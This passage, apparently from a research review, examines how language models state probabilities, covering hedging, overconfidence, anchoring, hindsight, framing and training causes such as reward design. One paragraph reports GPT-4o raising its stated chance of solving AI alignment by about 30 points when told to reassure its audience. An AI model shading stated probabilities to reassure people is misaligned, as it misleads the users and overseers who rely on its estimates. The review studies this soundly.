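| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% / 4.3% | 18.6 / 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% / 4.9% | 20.0 / 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% / 14.4% | 25.3 / 22.8 |
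| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% / 4.2% | 17.6 / 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% / 17.5% | 22.0 / 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | 38.8% / 22.5% | 26.6 / 24.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | 32.3% / 23.3% | 28.3 / 24.6 |

Like the average of several forecasts, the average of several estimates stays near 0% or 100% only if the estimates agree. For example, in Jhang's study of multiple estimates, GPT-6.1 Sol answered the question about the birdwatching truck driver with 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Those averaged 1.9%, and its single answer was 2%.

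Moving every answer closer to 50% would produce both changes in the table. Halving each answer's distance from 50%, for example, turns 95% into 72.5% and halves the response to every new fact. This roughly describes the two small models, but not Sonnet, which gave fewer extreme answers and still responded to new facts as strongly as before.

The photo captions come with no correct probabilities, so there is no way to tell whether fewer extreme probabilities are an improvement. If the evidence warrants 97%, a format that changes the answer from 97% to 85% makes it worse. The dataset also can't show whether the original movements were too large or too small, because it records only the direction in which each sentence should move the answer.

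One concern is that giving five estimates instead of one made Qwen3-8B change its answer more often without making it follow the evidence more often. With one estimate, its answer stayed exactly the same after about 20% of new facts, perhaps because it rounded to the same number both times. With five, this happened after only 5% of them. The share of answers that moved in the right direction stayed at 66%, while the share that moved in the wrong direction rose from 15% to 29%.

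In some models, averaging causes most of the lost movement. Gemma 4 31B moved 2.9 points less with the weighted average than with a single estimate, but 0.6 points more when Jhang used only the estimate that Gemma had weighted most heavily. In OLMo, the most heavily weighted estimate did no better than the average, so the estimates themselves had stopped changing with the evidence.

Asking for a short explanation before a single number may reduce extreme answers with less computation. In an exploratory test on 30 cases, writing two to four sentences before the number lowered the share of near-endpoint answers from 13% to 9% in GPT-4o mini and from 18% to 11% in GPT-4.1 mini. Average movement across the learned and heard versions barely changed in either model, whereas with five weighted estimates it fell by about 40%, from 22 points to 13 in GPT-4o mini and from 20 to 12 in GPT-4.1 mini.

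### When the outcome is already known

Jhang's November 2026 study of multiple estimates includes a question for which an extreme answer is right. For 90 of the ProbCOPA situations, the study asks how likely an effect is after stating that the effect happened.

The same experiment tests hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%.

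In Jhang's study, models first made a prediction without knowing the outcome. In other calls, they were told the outcome and had to reconstruct a prediction. Some of these calls included an instruction to set the outcome aside.

| Model | Shift from original prediction, told to ignore outcome (points) | Additional shift without that instruction (points) | Answer when the effect has happened: one estimate | Five estimates |
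|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +48.3 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +3.9 | 75% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | −1.9 | +11.0 | 94% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | −4.0 | +0.9 | 76% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +54.1 | 94% | 75% |

When told to ignore the outcome, no model showed the human hindsight bias. Most gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability than they had given it in advance, which looks like overcorrection. These shifts are much smaller than Fischhoff's 23 points. Some models may also have memorized the usual outcomes during training.

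The jumps of about 50 points without the instruction probably reflect a different reading of the question rather than a large hindsight bias. A model that has just learned that something happened can sensibly answer "about 100%" if it takes the question to be about the event itself. Sol seems to have done so, since it also gave 100% when asked directly about the stated event. Sonnet and Gemini at its high setting seem to have treated both questions partly as requests for a forecast, so their 75% may not mean that they doubted the outcome.

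Asking for five estimates lowered gpt-oss-120b's answer from 93% to 82%. Jhang can measure this error because the right answer is known. Qwen3-8B's answer fell by 19 points, but Jhang used that model only as a descriptive benchmark and preregistered no tests for it. Sonnet's answer moved 4 points closer to 100%, so the format doesn't harm every model.

The study had 45 preregistered tests across anchoring, hindsight, conjunctions and defaults. Eleven found an effect in a definite direction, seven of them in the hindsight experiment and four on conjunctions. Jhang also decided in advance the smallest effect worth attention, which was 5 points for probabilities. Only gpt-oss-120b's loss of accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold.

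### Anchors

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the percentage of African countries that belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Jhang tested anchoring on 50 questions about factual quantities rather than probabilities. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang presented each anchor as coming from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. To measure the anchors' effect, Jhang divided the log of the ratio between the two estimates by the log of the ratio between the two anchors. A result of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1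 means the estimates moved in full proportion to them. On this scale, the wheel-of-fortune experiment scores about 0.31, which is the log of 45/25 divided by the log of 65/10.

Random anchors had almost no average effect on the commercial models, which scored between −0.03 and 0.04. When the same numbers came from a reliable source, Sol scored 0.43 and Sonnet 0.49, while Gemini scored 0.22 at its low setting and 0.01 at its high setting. Sol and Sonnet therefore responded appropriately, with informative numbers affecting their answers more on average than random ones. The results for the two open models were too variable to interpret. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.95 with random anchors, with an error range of about −0.2 to 2.2.

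These models may resist random anchors because they have already learned the answers. In trial runs without anchors, the commercial models counted as having learned the true value for 70% to 85% of the questions, and a model that has learned a quantity can give it without relying on either kind of anchor. Probabilities of uncertain events might be easier to shift. The study's only evidence on this is a pilot with four calculation problems, in which GPT-4o mini's five-estimate answers were 3.3 points higher after high random anchors than after low ones.

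### Defaults, advice and failure rates

People often stay with the option already selected. In an online experiment that Johnson and Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. Some participants may have read the preselected option as a recommendation.

Jhang removed that possibility. The models read 32 everyday decisions between two options and gave the probability that one option was better for the person involved. The prompt might describe an option as the current arrangement or the prefilled choice, but it also stated that this had been determined by chance and that switching was free, so neither label should affect the answer. Moving a label from one option to the other changed the average probability by less than 2 points for every model, and the prefilled label had an average effect of exactly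 zero in Sol and both Gemini settings. For the two open models, the margins of error still allow effects of 5 points or more.

In another version, an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. Changing which option the adviser recommended moved the answers by 50 to 72 points. This change should affect the answers, but the study doesn't establish by how much. Asking for five estimates reduced the effect from 50 points to 27 for gpt-oss-120b and left it almost unchanged for Sol.

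The human figures come from choices people made, while the models gave probabilities about someone else's choice. A model could judge both options equally good and still leave the default in place when acting for a user, so these results don't rule out a default effect in its actions.

A model's answer should also stay the same whether a question describes the same rates as successes or as failures. Suppose a population is 60% group A and 40% group B, with success rates of 55% and 25%. The overall success rate is 43%, even if the question instead gives failure rates of 45% and 75%. In Jhang's follow-up tests on such problems, four models without a reasoning stage gave single answers that differed by 9.2 points on average between the two descriptions. The difference disappeared when the models wrote out the arithmetic.

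That average doesn't show that one model failed. Five weighted estimates reduced Gemma 4 26B's error by 31.5 points, so its error with one estimate was at least that large. That error alone would account for the four-model average of 7.9 points, so the other three models must have been almost exactly right under both descriptions, and Gemma's gap must have been about 37 points.

The best-known framing effect in people is also large, but it concerns choices rather than stated probabilities. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, 72% of people chose a programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives. Only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die.

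### Hopes and audiences

Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) tested for it in models from early 2025. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 read about a draw from an urn, a hurricane, a football match or a game of quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. The prompt gave a probability from simulations, such as 50%, so the right answer was to repeat it. Some prompts also asked the model to play a character who wanted or feared the outcome.

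Without a role to play, the models repeated the 50% they were given. Clear wishful thinking appeared only when they played characters in sports stories. As a football fan, Claude gave a very welcome result a probability of 66.5% and a very unwelcome one 40%. In a quidditch story, DeepSeek gave 62.5% and 33%. No model showed clear wishful thinking with the urn.

DeepSeek's results at other probabilities are harder to interpret. When the prompt gave an unwelcome outcome a 75% chance, DeepSeek answered 26% on average, with little variation. That is almost exactly the 25% chance that the outcome would not happen, so the model may have given the probability of the wrong outcome rather than shown wishful thinking.

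The second experiment used only the urn, with ten models. Its prompt added an instruction to consider human biases and a statement that the character felt "really hopeful". With these additions, three models showed a clear effect. Claude 3 Opus, for example, put the probability of welcome draws at 65.7% and of unwelcome ones at 35.5%. Because the prompt described a hopeful character and mentioned human biases, the result measures acting ability more than judgement. Yongsatianchot and Marsella contrast the results with human studies that found wishful thinking in abstract games of chance without any such prompting. In the earliest of these, from 1953, Irwin asked people whether they expected to draw a marked card. His results are counts of yes-or-no predictions, so they can't be compared directly with a shift in stated probability.

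A model may also state a different probability when the prompt says it is trying to reassure someone. In a small informal test, GPT-4o gave the probability that researchers will solve AI alignment before 2040, where alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The prompt named either a researcher or a policy-maker as the audience, and in half the conditions it added that the model was trying to reassure that person. Each condition had eight separate runs. Reassurance raised the most common answer by nearly 30 percentage points for both audiences, while the choice of audience made little difference.

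Eight runs on a single question are too few to measure the effect precisely, and nobody knows the right answer. The direction isn't surprising, because the prompt gave the model a reason to choose a high number. People also adjust the estimates they state. In a 2001 study by Lamont and Christakis, doctors treating terminally ill cancer patients said that in about 40% of cases they would give the patient a survival estimate different from their own, usually a longer one. The doctors had private estimates, but the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o had one. Repeating the question within one conversation also changed GPT-4o's answers, lowering them in the reassuring conditions and raising them in the others.

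## What could cause these patterns

An explanation of these errors must predict whether the stated probabilities shift toward 50% or toward 0% and 100%, and the evidence for it must rule out other causes of the same shift.

### Post-training

Alur and colleagues think models probably hedge in their forecasts because they were trained on human ratings. Direct tests of post-training have used quiz questions rather than forecasts, and they mostly show that post-training makes models more confident.

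In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open base models (text predictors before post-training) with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions. They averaged the token probabilities in each answer and counted the wrong answers that averaged at least 95%. Each base model gave 38 to 104 of these, and each post-trained version gave 560 to 2,061. The post-trained versions also gave more right answers at that level, so the counts alone exaggerate the change. Of all answers at 95% or above, 96% to 97% were right before post-training and 74% to 89% were right after.

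The chat format accounts for part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B, and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The base models made 63, 92 and 18 such errors. By these counts, the training itself accounts for most of the increase only in Mistral, where its share is slightly more than half, although they attribute most of the increase to training.

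Many developers use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The training score keeps improving as the gap between the two replies' log probabilities widens, however wide it already is. In one test, capping the gap reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method. This is better evidence about the cause than a before-and-after comparison, because only the training rule changed.

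OpenAI had described a similar pattern in its 2023 GPT-4 report. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model should be calibrated. If the model gives its answers a 70% probability on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions of text. Training it to predict text should therefore remove the error, but training on ratings has no such effect.

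Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and taking the share of responses with that meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step, so post-training isn't the only cause of poor calibration.

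These results don't cover the probability a model writes when asked for one, but two studies measured both kinds of probability before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured them for the six models in their study of users' and assistants' answers. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe tested three models on three sets of questions in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

| Average calibration error, in points | Before post-training | After |
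|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | 6 | 22 |
| Token probabilities, Proskurina and colleagues | 5 | 13 |
| Stated probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | 39 | 61 |
| Stated probabilities, Proskurina and colleagues | 31 | 25 |

The studies disagree about stated probabilities because they asked about different answers. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, and the base models often stated too little confidence in it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, got 82% of easy science questions right before and after post-training, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. Stated confidence rose in all nine of their comparisons, and calibration improved in six. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about the wrong options, so a general rise in confidence would make calibration worse.

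Post-training is therefore a good explanation for overconfidence about answers but a doubtful one for hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models, the programs that score replies in place of human raters during training, tend to give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are right. One kind of training could still produce both errors, since raters might prefer confidence about facts and caution about the future. Testing this would require comparing a model's forecasts before and after post-training, and no one seems to have published such a comparison.

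### Common numerals

Numerals such as 50 and 95 are probably more common in writing than 47 or 93. If models tend to produce common tokens, their stated probabilities will cluster on round numbers regardless of the evidence.

Dai and Wang looked for this in the token probabilities of two open models at the point where each states its confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of 5 had 92% and 94% of the probability among the most likely tokens. On a scale from 0 to 20, they had 67% and 70%. Dai and Wang attribute the drop to a shortage of round numbers on the shorter scale. But multiples of 5 make up a slightly larger share of the shorter scale (5 of 21 numbers) than of the longer one (21 of 101). The models may instead favor confidence levels of about 90% or 95%, which are 18 and 19 on the shorter scale, neither a multiple of 5. In that case, the probability of a number depends on the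 confidence it expresses as well as on how common the number is.

Dai and Wang also report a correlation above 0.9 between these token probabilities and how often the models write multiples of 5. A high correlation is almost guaranteed, because a model uses those probabilities to choose its number. A real test would compare the numbers the models write most often with how often each numeral appears in the training text, which Dai and Wang did not measure.

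Even if models state round numbers because those numerals are common in text, that would explain rounding but not a bias toward higher or lower answers. Rounding to the nearest 5 moves answers up about as often as down, except near the ends of the scale. The explanation also can't account for a model writing 60% for a bond index and 95% for a quiz answer, since both numbers are round. A separate possible explanation is that people usually write high numbers after the word "confidence" and models imitate them.

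### A few samples and a prior

The Bayesian Sampler combines a few imagined cases with a prior, which pulls its estimates toward 50%. Random miscounting would produce the same averages, and Zhu and Griffiths's results from language models fit both explanations.

Zhu and Griffiths observed that the models tended to show less shrinkage at lower temperatures. This favours random error, because lower temperatures make the choice of tokens less random, whereas a fixed prior should cause the same shrinkage at any temperature. But they give no figure for how much shrinkage remained, so a prior could still cause part of it.

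Varying the amount of evidence would better distinguish a prior from misreading. Suppose a model reads records in which 90% of coin tosses came up heads and states the probability of heads on the next toss. A prior worth one imaginary head and one imaginary tail would pull the stated probability toward 50% by less as the record gets longer, while misreading one toss in twelve would pull it by the same amount at any length.

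| Record | Answer with the prior | Answer with misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 9 heads in 10 tosses | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 90 heads in 100 tosses | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| 900 heads in 1,000 tosses | 89.9% | 83.3% |

A version of Li and colleagues' coin experiment could test this by varying the length of the record as well as the share of heads. The result would show how a model handles evidence in its prompt, but the model might handle what it learned in training differently.

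### Random error

Random errors can make a model's average answer look hedged even when none of its individual answers are. Suppose the right answer is 95%, and a model gives that answer in nine runs out of ten. In the tenth, it misreads the question as its opposite and answers 5%. The average is 86%. The √3 formula from the forecasting studies would raise this to 96%, so it would seem to correct for hedging even though the model never hedged.

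The same errors look like overconfidence when someone judges the runs one at a time. Suppose half of all events have a 95% chance and half have a 5% chance, and the model misreads one question in ten. Of every 100 answers of 95%, 90 are about likely events and 10 are about unlikely ones. The number of these events that happen is about

90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 86.

Events that a single run rates 95% likely therefore happen 86% of the time, so the single run is overconfident. Events that runs rate 86% likely on average happen 95% of the time, so the average is underconfident.

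*Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error could reconcile two bodies of research on people. Studies of conservatism, such as Edwards's with the poker chips, grouped questions by their correct probability and averaged people's answers. Studies of calibration grouped answers by their stated probability and counted how often they were right. When Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalysed three studies both ways, the first method showed underconfidence and the second showed overconfidence.

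They then reproduced both results with a model in which each answer is a person's true judgement plus random error. An answer of 95% is more likely than most to contain an upward error, so the true judgements behind such answers average below 95%. But when the true judgement is 95%, random error usually moves the answer down.

This fits the conflicting results on extremizing, which helped o3's averaged forecasts but slightly hurt GPT-5.1's single forecasts. But random error can't explain all the overconfidence in quizzes, because GPT-4's average confidence in Xiong and colleagues' tests was well above its accuracy. Grouping answers differently doesn't change that average, and random errors near the top of the scale should have lowered it.

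### Rewards for right answers

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't train it to write 30%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an observation by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

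A proper scoring rule removes this problem because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is one. If the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For an event with an 85% chance, the average penalty is 0.1275 for stating 85%, 0.19 for stating 60% and 0.15 for stating 100%. The rule therefore discourages both hedging and overconfidence.

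Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. An honest model's expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is still highest for the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but it doesn't work here. With it, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

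They trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One copy was trained only on whether its answers were right, and the other was also trained with the penalty. Accuracy was 62% with the penalty and 63% without it, but the calibration error was 3 points with it and 37 without. At 63% accuracy, an error of 37 points means that the model trained without the penalty stated a probability close to 100% almost every time. On six other sets of questions, the error was 21 points with the penalty and 46 without, compared with 40 for the base model.

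Rewards can't be the only source of overconfidence, because the base model was already overconfident on the training task. Its accuracy of 40% and calibration error of 53 points imply an average confidence of about 93%. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, the same base model's average confidence was between 27% and 60%. A base model's stated confidence evidently depends heavily on the questions and the prompt.

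Instructions had much less effect than the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained without the penalty to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. Dai and Wang found that telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster barely changed how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Training with the penalty still leaves answers bunched on a few high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards for answers it tries and so learns little about numbers it rarely writes. Suppose the right number is 40%, but a model writes 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 40% in the other. The push toward 40% is then proportional to 0.01 × 0.99.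 If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be proportional to 0.5 × 0.5, about 25 times as strong.

In one study of three models, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers also clustered at high confidence. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

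Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. They had the model attempt each problem 50 times and gave each attempt a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a problem 60% of the time, its right attempts got a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target over all 50 attempts was still 60%. They then chose equal numbers of examples for each target, so the model practised stating confidence across the whole scale. This reduced the calibration error after reinforcement learning from 14 points to 9 on mathematics, and from 31 to 18 on other questions.

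*ConfTuner* (2025) describes training that applies the Brier score directly to the token probabilities of the possible confidence numbers, without trial and error. In theory, a model trained this way puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. A model that always writes the same number for a question can therefore still be well calibrated, provided that number is the closest one to its true chance.

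Using scoring rules to train forecasters carries a different risk, which is that their forecasts can become too extreme. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on the outcomes of events improved Brier scores by 5% to 10% in earlier work, but that long training can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. Each question has only one outcome, so a model that sees the question many times scores best by memorizing that outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also found that a standard training method could make forecasts extremely overconfident.

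Training a model to match market prices avoids rewarding it for recalling a memorized outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way improved from −1.66 to about −0.42 on a logarithmic score where higher is better. Answering 50% every time would score −0.69, so the untrained model's much lower score suggests that it was making confident errors rather than hedging.

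### Certainty as a default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) searched the internal values of Qwen3-4B, a small open model run with reasoning off, for the source of its overconfidence. The model read 450 short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil could be in the red or the blue one. In stories that left the question open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when completing a sentence, 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and 80% when rating its confidence from 1 to 5.

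The last figure may be too high. The model had to rate its confidence in the answer without first giving one, so a rating of 5 could mean certainty that the story left the question open.

The researchers then used transcoders, tools that break a model's internal computation into separate features, each active on particular kinds of text. They found a small group of features that pushed the model toward words such as "might". When they suppressed the top 20, the model's success rate on open stories it had previously got right fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model expresses certainty by default, and uncertainty only when a few dedicated features override it.

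Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 wrong ratings. The researchers had identified the features by their effect on words, so a weaker effect on numbers isn't surprising. In the cases with wrong ratings, the model also already gave the rating "5" an average token probability of 95%. The result comes from one small model, and a tendency to default to certainty would not explain forecasts that stay too close to 50%.

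*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar method to change stated confidence. It found a pattern that tracks stated confidence in the internal values of base models from three families. Adding this pattern to the post-trained versions changed their stated confidence, so post-training had not erased the mechanism. Adjusting internal values this way also reduced the calibration error of three models on mathematics problems, from 15, 35 and 36 points to 4, 3 and 11.
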